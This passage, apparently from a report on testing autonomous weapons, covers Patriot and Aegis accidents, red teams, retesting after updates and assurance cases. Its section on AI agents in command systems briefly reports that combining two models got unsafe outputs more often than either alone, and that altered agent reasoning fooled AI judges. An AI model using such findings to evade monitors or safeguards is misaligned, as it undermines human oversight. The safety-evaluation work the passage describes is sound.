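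*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, adds that such "ghost tracks" could appear when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. If that happened at Karbala, the second battery's report was hardly independent confirmation of the first, because the two radars may have created the false missile together. Operators who rely on agreement between sensors need to know whether the sensors can share an error, as do designers who combine two recognition programs.

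The Army had introduced standby as a safety measure within ten days of the first accident. A rehearsal with an unarmed launcher could have shown what "ready" would do in automatic mode.

After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during that campaign.

### How bad was the record?

Hawley reports that American Patriots made 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, so the Patriots destroyed one friendly aircraft in about 20,500 sorties.

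Both figures are correct, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. For 99% of its engagements to be correct under those conditions, the Patriot could have shot at no more than about one in 450,000 friendly flights. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 1.35 million friendly flights without a wrong shot. At the accident rate seen in Iraq, a live trial with 500 friendly flights would have had about a 2% chance of producing any accidents.

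Simulation is the only practical way to generate so many flights. In 2005, DOT&E wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulators connected to the real equipment and loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Without friendly aircraft in the simulation, a system that fires at everything would score well.

### What the tests had already found

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and information about it was not incorporated into operator training or battle procedures. The Army assumed operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but no test had checked whether they could.

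The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion about IFF. The encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust repair. The panel also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would suit a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for the war in Iraq, where the batteries faced nine missiles in 30 days. It wanted operators to have more control and to train in confusing situations with surprises. The full report is classified, and the public summary contains almost nothing about formal tests.

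A systems engineer told Hawley that the contractor had adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost no friendly aircraft would have been that high, and commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where airliners and returning bombers fly. When the Army first fielded it in the 1980s, official guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

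That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because they had too little time to fire by hand. Hawley says the apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automation in air defence, and 12 years later a specialist from the Army's investigation told him he had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq.

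In response to the accidents, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. It also produced a large software upgrade and tested it with troops in about 2006. Hawley, an evaluator in that test, reported that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He attributes some of this to poor preparation of the test crews, which also made the results hard to interpret. The request to release the upgrade mostly did not address these problems. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

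Specialists disagree about what kind of failure the Patriot accidents were. Some apply the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with little slack eventually fail through interactions that nobody could foresee. Hawley uses the term for the Patriot. *Machine Failing* argues instead that the most important errors came years earlier, when developers wrote the software with little advice from its users and tested it with those users only after major changes had become too expensive.

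The dispute affects how much to expect from testing. If unforeseeable interactions cause most accidents, more tests will help only a little. If known faults cause them, the tests may already be good enough, and the weakness is in how officials use the results. The ghost tracks fit the theory of normal accidents fairly well, as *Machine Failing* concedes, but the Tornado case fits it badly because both the misclassification and the unreliable IFF were known.

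### Software faults and a broken pin

The Patriot had failed in the opposite way in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, when a battery did not intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew with every hour it ran, making its tracking less precise. *Machine Failing* reports that specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it. A properly run test of a few hours could have passed the software, because the fault became serious only after longer continuous use than the developers had planned for.

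The same study describes weak testing of the Aegis system carried by the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Some of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. The display did not show the rate of change of altitude, so operators had to calculate it during combat from readings taken at different times. One of the system's engineers, who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for adding an indicator that showed this rate.

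Auditors interviewed people about the Aegis tests before the accident and published their report three weeks after it, so hindsight had little influence on their findings. In the trials, threats came from a predictable area, and crews could tell an attack was about to begin because other aircraft left. Crews who know when and where to expect an attack never have to consider that the aircraft on the screen may be an airliner.

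Some accidents with automated weapons have causes other than software. On 12 October 2007, a computer-aided anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at a South African army training centre at Lohatla. It was one of eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns in a line, 20 metres apart, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Technicians had just finished repairing the gun when it swung 90 degrees to the left, towards the other guns, and fired.

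A military board of inquiry found that a mechanical connection between a hand-operated selector and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, though many people had suspected the software. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended redesigning and retesting the guns before the army accepted them back.

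Engelbrecht (2008) reports in *Software acquitted* that the police also ruled out software and negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, disagreed about negligence. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, physical barriers that keep the gun from turning outside a safe arc and cut its power if it reaches the limit.

If the board was right, no test of the targeting software would have prevented these deaths. An acceptance trial of new guns in 1991 might not have prevented them either, if the pins broke through years of use. Inspecting the guns would have worked much better, because 10 of the 48 were damaged and a mechanic who opened ten at random would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one sheared pin. Young's end-stops would have helped whatever the cause, because a steel barrier stops a gun whether a software error or a broken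 pin makes it turn.

### Enemies who look for weak conditions

None of these accidents required a clever enemy. But an enemy who uses successful tactics more often can make test results a poor guide to combat, as the table illustrates with invented figures for the desert drone.

| Condition | Share of test flights | Drone fails in | Share of attacks after the enemy adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasures | 70% | 2% | 10% |
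| Weak jamming | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong jamming | 8% | 40% | 30% |
| Good decoys | 2% | 60% | 50% |

The drone fails in about 8% of the test flights and in 43% of the later attacks. More test flights with the same mix of conditions would only make the 8% estimate more precise. When an enemy can choose the conditions, the useful figure is the failure rate in the worst condition they can create, which is 60% here.

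The enemy can find that condition in few attempts. Suppose it tries ten countermeasures against 20 drones each. Nine have no effect, so the drones still fail about 8% of the time, but the tenth makes them fail 60% of the time. If the enemy adopts whatever produces at least six failures in 20, it will miss the effective countermeasure less than once in 500 such searches and adopt a useless one in about 3% of them. The search takes 200 drones, all supplied by the attacker. Testers need many more flights because they have to rule out small failure rates, whereas the enemy is looking for a large one.

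An enemy may be able to defeat a system with existing weapons. In 2003, the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and a probable ninth. Even nine successes out of nine would rule out only failure rates above 28%, at 95% confidence, and only for similar missiles. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) cites analyst Victoria Samson, who pointed out that these missiles were slower and easier to hit than Scuds. But the Patriots could not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. Anyone planning to attack a Patriot battery after 2003 could read the same record and choose cruise missiles.

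Makers add autonomy partly to overcome countermeasures. If jamming breaks a drone's radio link in the last seconds of an attack, the maker can let the drone steer itself to a target the pilot has already chosen. The enemy then gains less from jamming the link and more from confusing the camera, and the pilot may no longer be able to call off the attack. Testing the earlier version under jamming would not reveal either weakness.

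CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (March 2025) mentioned reports of "basic autonomy" guiding drones in Ukraine. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) found, partly from interviews with members of the Ukrainian armed forces, that drones were becoming more autonomous but still needed significant involvement from pilots. The combat record in Ukraine, like the hit rates described earlier, is therefore little evidence of how well drones would choose their own targets.

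An average over a whole war can also hide the enemy's adaptation. If a drone hits its target in 80% of attacks in the first month and 30% in the third, with the same number of attacks in each, its average for the two months is 55%, which is far from the rate in either month and a poor forecast for the fourth.

### Test teams that play the enemy

Armed forces can try to find the conditions in which a weapon performs poorly before the enemy does. They ask a team of specialists, often called a red team, to make the weapon fail. The team might include radio engineers, programmers and soldiers who have fought against drones. The organisers decide how much the team may know about the weapon, how much time the team has and what equipment it may use.

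These decisions affect the result as much as the weapon does. A team that has only watched the drone fly is like an enemy early in a war. A team with the drone's software is closer to an enemy who has captured one, and should find more weaknesses in the same time. Organisers who want a realistic answer can give the team little access at first and increase it in stages, recording what the team achieves at each stage.

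The result is a list of weaknesses, ideally with the time, money and knowledge each took to exploit, rather than a failure rate. If a team tries 40 ideas and none works, the zero-failure formula does not apply, because the 40 ideas are not a random sample of what an enemy might think of, and one the team did not try may work every time.

Two teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. If the teams search independently and all weaknesses are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 remain. But teams with the same training tend to find the same weaknesses, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Obscure weaknesses also make the estimate too low, because both teams are likely to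 miss them.

CNAS recommends giving developers and testers common, validated simulation tools, which may include shared models of enemy threats. This would save each programme from building its own, but an error in a shared model would affect every programme that used it. A useful check would be a red team from another service or an allied country that uses its own intelligence.

Someone also has to act on a red team's findings. ARI argues that vulnerability to an adversary is a design problem that operators can do little about once a weapon is in service, so it wants certification before the government awards a contract. The Patriot's history supports ARI's argument about timing. But certification that early can cover only the enemy tactics known at the time, so it cannot replace later attempts to defeat the finished weapon. Steckler wants the Pentagon to adopt autonomous drones faster,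 but advises it to invest in red teams and test environments instead of dismantling its testing capacity.

### What accident and combat records leave out

The accidents in this chapter are well known because they killed people whose deaths their own government or a foreign one had strong reasons to investigate. Errors that kill no one can be missing from the record. If Hawley is right about the Karbala case, the Patriot fired at a missile that did not exist, and would have done so even with no aircraft nearby. Without the F/A-18, there might have been no accident to investigate.

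Selective investigation can also distort who appears to be at risk. Suppose a weapon causes 10 accidents that harm its own side and 30 that harm civilians in enemy territory. If investigators document 90% of the accidents that harm its own side and 10% of those that harm civilians, the record contains nine of the first kind and three of the second. A reader would conclude that three-quarters of the accidents harm friendly forces, when the true share is a quarter.

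Near misses leave even less evidence. Hawley knows of close calls between Patriots and friendly aircraft in 1991 only from anecdotes. *Machine Failing* reports that before the Tornado was lost, pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. A count of those locks could have been the best safety data available.

Successes can be just as hard to establish. According to MIT Technology Review, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the Patriot's maker, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation contradicted him in 1992. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) were still reviewing the dispute eight years after the war, in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. An explosion in the sky does not prove that the interceptor destroyed the warhead. The Army therefore came to trust automatic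 mode on the basis of combat experience that was uncertain.

Even a thorough investigation may concentrate on the wrong people. According to *Machine Failing*, the Pentagon's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis. Investigators can interview a crew within days, but they need much longer to trace a decision engineers made about a display a decade earlier. Information about that decision is more useful to testers trying to prevent the next accident.

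Secrecy and delay limit what outsiders can learn from deployed weapons. Central Command took 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 shootdown, and then published only a summary. Outsiders do not know how often most weapons have been used, so they cannot calculate accident rates. The Patriot in 2003 is unusual because the number of engagements is public.

A friendly jet was again mistaken for a missile on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, as Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025), published almost a year later, describes the strike group hearing "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The senior officer who reviewed the case wanted dozens of Navy units and commands to receive the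 report. Sharing it that widely is sensible, though it is hard to tell from outside how much of the error came from the ship's equipment and how much from its crew.

### Is combat the best test?

Evidence from combat has advantages over evidence from tests. It comes from real conditions, so nobody has to guess what the enemy will do, how tired the crews will be or which codes somebody will forget to load. No test range could have reproduced the 41,000 sorties flown past the Patriots. Hawley thought the lessons of 2003 were especially valuable because they came from "the crucible of combat operations" and not just from tests or simulated exercises.

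Combat is a poor experiment, however, because nobody chooses or repeats the conditions, and the recordings are often incomplete. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot accidents, even with three incidents, several official investigations and the cooperation of two governments. In 1991, the Army also drew too much confidence from a short war against one kind of missile.

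The stronger objection is moral. When a weapon's users learn from its failures in combat, crews and bystanders are the ones harmed, and the bystanders have not agreed to take part. The Tornado's crew died partly because of a misclassification problem that testers had already found, so the Army learned little from the incident that it could not have known from its own test reports.

An army can reduce the risk by bringing a weapon into use gradually, with a narrow task, good recording equipment and a rule for when to stop. Hawley similarly recommends that crews build trust in automation through experience, separately for each kind of situation. But restrictions need testing too, as the standby order of 2003 showed, and so do repairs made after an accident.

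How much a weapon should be tested before deployment depends on how much harm its early mistakes would do. If the desert drone attacks the wrong object once in 20 flights, its users will on average see the first mistake on the 20th. On a test range, the drone would destroy a mock-up of a bus, but in a war the bus could be carrying passengers, and investigators might never reach the wreck to find out why the drone attacked it.

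## When the system or its surroundings change after the test

If investigators did reach the wreck and learned why the drone had attacked the bus, engineers would correct its software. Test results from the old version would apply to the new one only if someone could show that the differences did not matter. The same is true of applying old test results to an unchanged drone in new surroundings.

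### Which earlier results still count

| Change | Earlier results that may still count | What would justify keeping them |
|---|---|---|
| New hand-written software, such as a route planner | Tests of the airframe, camera and recognition software | Engineers kept the new code separate and tested its connections to the rest |
| Retrained recognition model | Tests of other parts, and flights in which both models would have acted alike | Replaying recorded flights through the new model |
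| Compression for a smaller processor | Most recognition scores | Both versions agree on a large, varied set of pictures |
| New camera | Tests of flight and radio links, if weight and power hardly change | Flights with both cameras, compared picture by picture |
| New theatre | Results for conditions that occur in both places | Separate records for each condition |
| New targets | Tests of the drone's time and area limits | Proof that the update left those limits alone |
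| New enemy countermeasure | Results for attacks without it | Reports of how often the enemy uses it |
| Learning during use | Tests of functions that learning cannot alter | Locks on those functions, with regular repeat tests |

After retraining a drone, testers can replay recordings of old flights to reduce the number of new flights they need. Suppose the old version completed 299 flights without a wrong attack, and the testers run the camera recordings through the new version. If it produces the same outputs throughout 293 flights, and nothing else about the drone has changed, it would have flown them in the same way, so they count for the new version too. In the other six, it would have acted differently at some point. The testers have to repeat those six in simulation or on the range, and cannot leave them out, because retraining changed the drone's behavior in them. Replaying also proves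 little if the engineers used the same recordings to retrain the drone.

Compression usually means storing a model's numbers less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. The Department of Defense tells operational testers to consider its effects. One of the methods in its manual is differential testing, in which testers give similar programs the same inputs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. The comparison also puts a limit on the damage:

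error rate of compressed version ≤ error rate of full version + rate of disagreement

If the full version is wrong about at most 0.1% of pictures and the two versions disagree about at most 0.02%, the compressed version is wrong about at most 0.12%. This limit applies only to the kinds of pictures used in the comparison. If a drone examines 36,000 pictures an hour, the two versions could disagree about up to seven of them each hour, so testers still have to find out what the drone would do in those cases.

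In a new theatre, testers can reuse their results for each condition and change only how much each one counts, based on how often that condition occurs there. But even a small share of attacks in untested conditions can leave the overall failure rate uncertain. Suppose 90% of attacks will take place in conditions where the drone errs at most once in 1,000, and 10% in snow, where nobody has flown it. Because the drone could fail every time in snow, the old results cannot rule out an overall failure rate of about 10%.

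Adding a new target to a drone's list can invalidate earlier test results for objects that are not targets. If the Army adds a lorry-mounted rocket launcher, a drone that could previously ignore all lorries has to distinguish the launcher from ordinary ones. The earlier tests in which it ignored lorries no longer show that it will ignore ordinary lorries.

Users can also give a weapon a new task without altering it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb meant for fixed targets such as buildings. Operators later found ways to use it against moving vehicles. The department expects that testers will have to prove such an adaptation works if the weapon is autonomous.

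Systems that learn during use are not yet widespread, but their test results would be "a snapshot", in the guidebook's words. A vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches might learn to avoid brown surfaces, including brown soil that it could cross safely. Software that keeps learning from common situations can forget rare ones, so a drone that saw no ambulances for six months might become worse at recognising them. If 100 drones learned separately, the Army would soon have 100 different versions. The department still sees an advantage in such systems, because a weapon that never changes is easier for an enemy to predict.

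### What the American directive requires after a change

After a weapon's initial operational testing, its first full operational test, the 2023 directive requires programmes to collect data on the weapon as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. They must also test every further change to make sure it has not degraded "critical safety features", using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible.

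The Department of Defense directive does not define "critical safety feature". For the desert drone, such features would surely include the operator's command to call off an attack and the rule that stops the drone at the edge of its search area. They might not include the ability to recognise a bus. In that case, engineers could retrain the recognition software and satisfy this requirement by showing that the stop command still works.

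The tests must also identify any new operating states. An operating state is one or more variables that describe the system's status, and a state transition matrix shows which states the system can move between.

| From | To transit | To search | To track | To attack | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Search | No | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | No | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
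| Attack | No | No | No | – | Yes |
| Return | No | No | No | No | – |

Once this drone starts an attack, it can only hit something or break off and return, so it makes at most one dive per flight.

An update might add a waiting state, in which the drone circles after losing its radio link. Each new or revised state needs additional tests suited to it, as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. For the waiting state, testers might check whether the drone stays inside its area and what it does when the link returns.

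Another update might let the drone return from attack to search without adding a new state, so that it can look for another target after breaking off. Each state works as before, but the drone can now dive several times in one flight. If each dive has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting the wrong object, five dives raise the risk per flight from 0.1% to about 0.5%. The drone might also find the same bus again. This is presumably why, under the directive, changes to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system.

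These rules catch more changes when engineers describe the states in more detail. If engineers also record whether the radio link works and whether the warhead is armed, the drone has 20 states instead of five, and 380 possible moves between them instead of 20. Retraining the recognition software may not alter the matrix, although it can change which objects cause the drone to move from tracking to attack. The rules therefore suit hand-written logic better than learned software.

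For changes outside the weapon, the directive requires the armed force that owns it to set up monitoring that will show when a new design or environment calls for more testing. The department's manual adds that programme managers should decide in advance which events will trigger new operational tests. Deciding in advance is sensible because an army in the middle of a campaign will be reluctant to conclude that its drones need more testing.

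### Who decides that a change is substantial

An approved autonomous weapon must go through both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The difference must be large enough that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon.

The directive sets no threshold for "substantially" and does not specify who decides whether a change meets it. The armed service seems to decide first, because it submits weapons for review. It does not have to ask the working group for advice on this decision or on exemptions. The service must record an exemption, but the directive does not require it to record a decision that an update falls within an old approval.

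The wording also gives services a reason to request broad approvals. If the officials approved the drone for "armoured vehicles in arid terrain", the service could probably move it from one desert to another without a review, but it might need one if the approval named a single desert. A broad approval is reasonable only if the tests were equally broad.

Small changes can also add up. If each of 30 updates changes the drone's answer on 1% of pictures, the last version could differ from the approved one on up to 30%, though no single update looked substantial. Testers can guard against this by comparing every update with both the approved version and the previous one.

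In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. This matters for updates because a modification that makes an existing weapon autonomous also requires a senior review, unless the weapon's intended use is exempt. Engineers who add a better tracking function to a homing missile may disagree with lawyers about whether the change makes the missile autonomous.

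### Regression testing, drift detection and reversion

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing that worked has been broken. The department wants testers to automate it as far as possible. Testers can miss new errors if they compare only totals. Suppose the old version mislabels 1,000 of 100,000 archived pictures and the new one mislabels 800. The new version may have corrected 500 old mistakes and made 300 new ones, perhaps including labeling buses as tanks, so someone should look at those 300 pictures.

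A regression test can only repeat situations that testers have already thought of. To notice new situations, testers need drift detection, which compares data from service with data from the tests. If a drone marked 2% of objects as targets during testing, it should mark about 20 of the next 1,000 in service, and would rarely mark more than 33 by chance. If it marks 50, something has probably changed. There may be more tanks, or a local model of tractor may resemble a tank, and a person has to examine the pictures to find out which.

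In war, the data for this comparison will often be incomplete. A drone that destroys itself in an attack leaves no recording unless it transmitted one first, and jamming may prevent that. The flights that went worst may therefore be missing. Good decoys are also hard to detect this way, because the enemy has designed them to produce the same data as real tanks.

When monitoring reveals a problem, the manual calls for ways to disengage the system, return to an earlier version or switch to a safer mode. In a safer mode, the drone might ask an operator to approve each target. An earlier version has a longer test record, but it also has the fault that the update corrected, and it may not work with a camera the Army has fitted since. If the problem is a new enemy decoy, the earlier version may be no better. Testers should therefore test the switch back to the earlier version before soldiers need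 it.

### Fast corrections and slow tests

The directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy with new data to correct unintended behaviour. But each corrected version has undergone less testing than the one it replaces.

Whether to release a correction at once depends on how serious the known fault is. In the following example, a correction prevents nine out of ten wrong attacks but has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that makes one flight in ten go wrong. Further tests reduce that chance to 0.5%.

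| Wrong attacks per flight | Old version | Correction released at once | Correction released after more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | 1 in 50 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 400 |
| Minor fault | 1 in 500 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 1,400 |

Even a hasty correction of the serious fault is better than continuing to fly the old version, though grounding the drones during the tests would be safer still. Hastily correcting the minor fault, however, makes the drone more dangerous. Risk also accumulates with each update, so even with the further tests, a year of weekly updates would have about a 23% chance of introducing at least one such fault.

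Engineers can shorten retesting by keeping safety-critical software separate from the rest, a method called code isolation. They can then test changes to non-critical parts lightly and run the full series only for changes to critical ones. An update to the drone's maintenance log, for instance, would not require new attack flights. Code isolation helps less with recognition software, which is safety-critical and will probably need many of the corrections.

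Continuous testing after fielding could also help, but according to the department's guidebook, contracts may not provide for it and current policy does not always support it.

Policy has moved towards faster updates. Under a January 2026 strategy memo, a primary criterion for future purchases is whether suppliers can deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memo lists testing among the areas where "blockers" may slow fielding, and it lets a monthly board waive requirements not set by statute. Defense Secretary Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures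 for AI-assisted software development*, reports that new guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September. This guidance may make updates even more frequent.

Hegseth is right that delay harms the military, since soldiers may have to fight with a drone that the enemy has learned to fool. The directive is a department policy, not a statute, so the board could presumably waive some of its retesting rules. That would save time but would not make the new version any safer. Federal law separately requires operational tests of major programmes.

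### AI agents in command systems

AI agents are even harder to retest. These programs pursue a goal over many steps, select which sources to consult and may store what they find. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of such agents to help commanders. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Software that only presents options is not a weapon, so the directive's retesting rules do not cover it, and the manual for operational testers excludes generative AI.

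The department has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" of the network. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether current methods can support such promises. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, including that repeated trials come from a stable process and that results stay valid until someone declares a change. They concluded that AI agents weaken all eight assumptions.

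A planning agent may give two headquarters different plans for the same problem, even if neither has made a mistake. This makes ordinary regression testing misleading. If an unchanged agent succeeds in 90% of runs and testers run each of 100 tasks twice, one run will succeed and the other fail on about 18 tasks. To reliably detect a drop in the success rate from 90% to 80% after an update, they would need about 200 runs of each version.

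An agent can also change without a software update. Richard and colleagues describe one that maintains a picture of activity at sea across successive watches. It passes on both observations and its own inferences to the next officer, who cannot tell them apart. The agent's memory now affects its behaviour in ways the testers never saw, but the software version is the same, so current practice does not prompt a retest. An agent's priorities may also shift, and an outside observer cannot tell whether it reordered its tasks because of new intelligence or because it misunderstood its orders.

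Adding an agent to a team can invalidate earlier test results for the whole team. In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it suggests that testers should re-examine the whole team when it gains a member.

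Testers could run an agent many times from the same starting memory to measure its normal variation. They could also keep a frozen copy of the approved version and periodically give it some of the inputs that the agent in service receives. If the two diverge by more than the normal variation, that could trigger a new approval process even if nobody has declared a change. Such a divergence is not always a fault, because the agent in service may have learned something useful.

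Many of these methods are new, and few people have tried them on military systems. Richard and colleagues think the evidence can support narrow claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined role or cannot take certain actions without authorisation, but not broad claims about how a whole system will behave.

The underlying models will also change. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If testers ran each of 500 tasks 200 times on a new model, they would have 100,000 results. At five minutes a run, 100 computers could produce them in three and a half days. A person who needed ten minutes to judge each result would take about nine working years.

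Testers could use another AI model as the judge, but Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no AI judge performed well on every type of task. In another study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They consider automated judges better suited to sorting results for human review than to certifying a system.

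## How the evidence is combined in a decision to field

The senior officials described earlier decide whether to field most autonomous weapons, and every piece of evidence they receive is partial. One way to combine this evidence is an assurance case, which the Department of Defense describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, secure and fit for its purpose.

### An assurance case for a patrol vehicle

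Suppose the Army wants an uncrewed armed vehicle to patrol the land around a remote ammunition depot. Once a soldier switches it on, it can fire at enemy armoured vehicles without further human approval. The main claim in its assurance case might be that, on no more than one patrol in 1,000, it will fire at something its commander did not want attacked.

The claim applies only to a stated environment. Here that is flat desert with dry weather and some dust, a closed strip of land 2 km wide that civilians may not enter, an operator who watches by radio, and an enemy who can jam or spoof satellite navigation. The claim is too broad to test directly, so it is divided into sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it.

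| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| It fires only at armoured vehicles | 50,000 withheld pictures, a million simulated patrols and 120 live runs without a wrong attack | The live runs alone rule out only error rates above 2.5%; no picture shows a lorry under a camouflage net |
| It fires only inside the strip | Mathematical proof of the firing rule; 40 live runs at the boundary | The proof assumes that the vehicle's calculated position is right |
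| An operator can stop it in time | Soldiers stopped 47 of 48 staged mistakes | The soldiers were rested and expected mistakes |
| It stops safely after a fault | A monitor reacted correctly to 60 planted faults | Testers chose the faults |
| Civilians rarely enter the strip | Six months of camera records show a stray herder or lorry on one patrol in 50 | The records leave out the spring grazing season |
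| Soldiers will use it as approved | A training course and a written test | Nobody has tested the soldiers again months later |

The case also needs an argument that connects the sub-claims to the main claim. Inside the strip, a wrong attack can happen only if a stray is there, the software misclassifies it as a target and the operator fails to step in. The live runs are compatible with a software error rate as high as one in 40, and the operator trial with a miss rate as high as about one in 10. Multiplying these rates by the rate of strays, one in 50 patrols, gives one wrong attack in 20,000 patrols, far fewer than the claim allows.

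But the multiplication is valid only if the three events are independent. A dust storm could at once make herders lose their way, blur the vehicle's camera and hide the mistake from the operator. Suppose there is a storm on one patrol in 50, and that during storms strays are in the strip one time in five, the software is wrong about them half the time, and the operator misses four mistakes out of five. Storms alone would then cause a wrong attack on one patrol in 625, making the main claim false even though everything in the table is true.

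The department calls such challenges "defeaters" and wants authors to list and answer them. The Army could answer this one by testing in dust, adding a radar, or narrowing the claim so that the vehicle has to return to the depot when a storm begins. The people who write the case usually work for the programme and want approval, so it makes sense for someone else to look for defeaters too.

Assurance cases take a lot of work, and the department concedes that it is hard to say how confident a reader should be in the whole argument. If officials were 95% sure of each of the six sub-claims, they could be anywhere from 70% to 95% sure that all six were true, depending on how far the doubts overlap. (If the doubts were independent, the figure would be 74%.)

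The evidence also has to start accumulating long before anyone writes the final case. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, slides from the research organisation MITRE for the Pentagon's developmental test office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) propose treating testing as a process that informs officials about risk from the start, rather than a single event. They suggest checklists that show testers where to look. For example, testers should test hardware up to its limits if the developers have defined them, and until it fails if they have not.

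### Two tests with the same blind spot

Both the withheld pictures and the simulated patrols support the first sub-claim, so it is tempting to multiply their strengths. If each test misses a serious flaw 10% of the time and the two are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

The last factor is 10% only if the second test is no more likely to miss a flaw when the first test has missed it. But suppose the simulator's designers copied their lorries from the picture archive. If the archive has no lorry under a camouflage net, neither does the simulator. In the worst case, the second test misses every flaw that the first one missed, and the chance that both miss a flaw stays at 10%.

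The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of serious flaws are undetectable by either test, and each test independently misses about 5.3% of the others. Each test still misses 10% of all serious flaws, and together they miss 5.3%. Adding a third test of the same kind would lower the combined figure only to 5.0%, while adding a live trial instead, one that misses 30% of flaws of every kind, would lower it to 1.6%. A fairly poor test of a different kind can therefore be more useful than another good test of the same kind.

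Whether the tests share a blind spot can change a decision. If officials initially put the probability of a serious flaw in the vehicle at 20%, two independent passes reduce it to 0.25%, by the Bayesian reasoning described earlier. If the tests share their blind spot completely, the same two favourable reports leave it at 2.4%, nearly ten times as high.

Testers can ask whether two tests used the same pictures, the same intelligence about the enemy or the same planners' idea of what a depot looks like. They can also plant 50 known flaws in copies of the software and see which ones each test misses. If each test misses five, both would rarely miss more than one or two of the same flaws by chance. If both miss the same four, the tests overlap in what they fail to catch. This method finds only some of the overlap, because testers cannot plant a flaw that nobody has imagined.

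### Hazard analysis of the whole control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that lets analysts look more systematically for flaws nobody has thought of. It treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen because a part breaks, but also because every part works and somebody gives the wrong command, or the right one at the wrong time.

In the first, analysts decide which losses they want to prevent. One loss would be the death of a depot worker, and a hazard that could lead to it is the gun firing while a worker is in its line of fire.

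In the second, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The commander instructs the operator, the operator sends orders to the vehicle's software, and the software controls the wheels and the gun. Video and status messages travel the other way. A good diagram also includes the mechanics and the guard who opens the gate.

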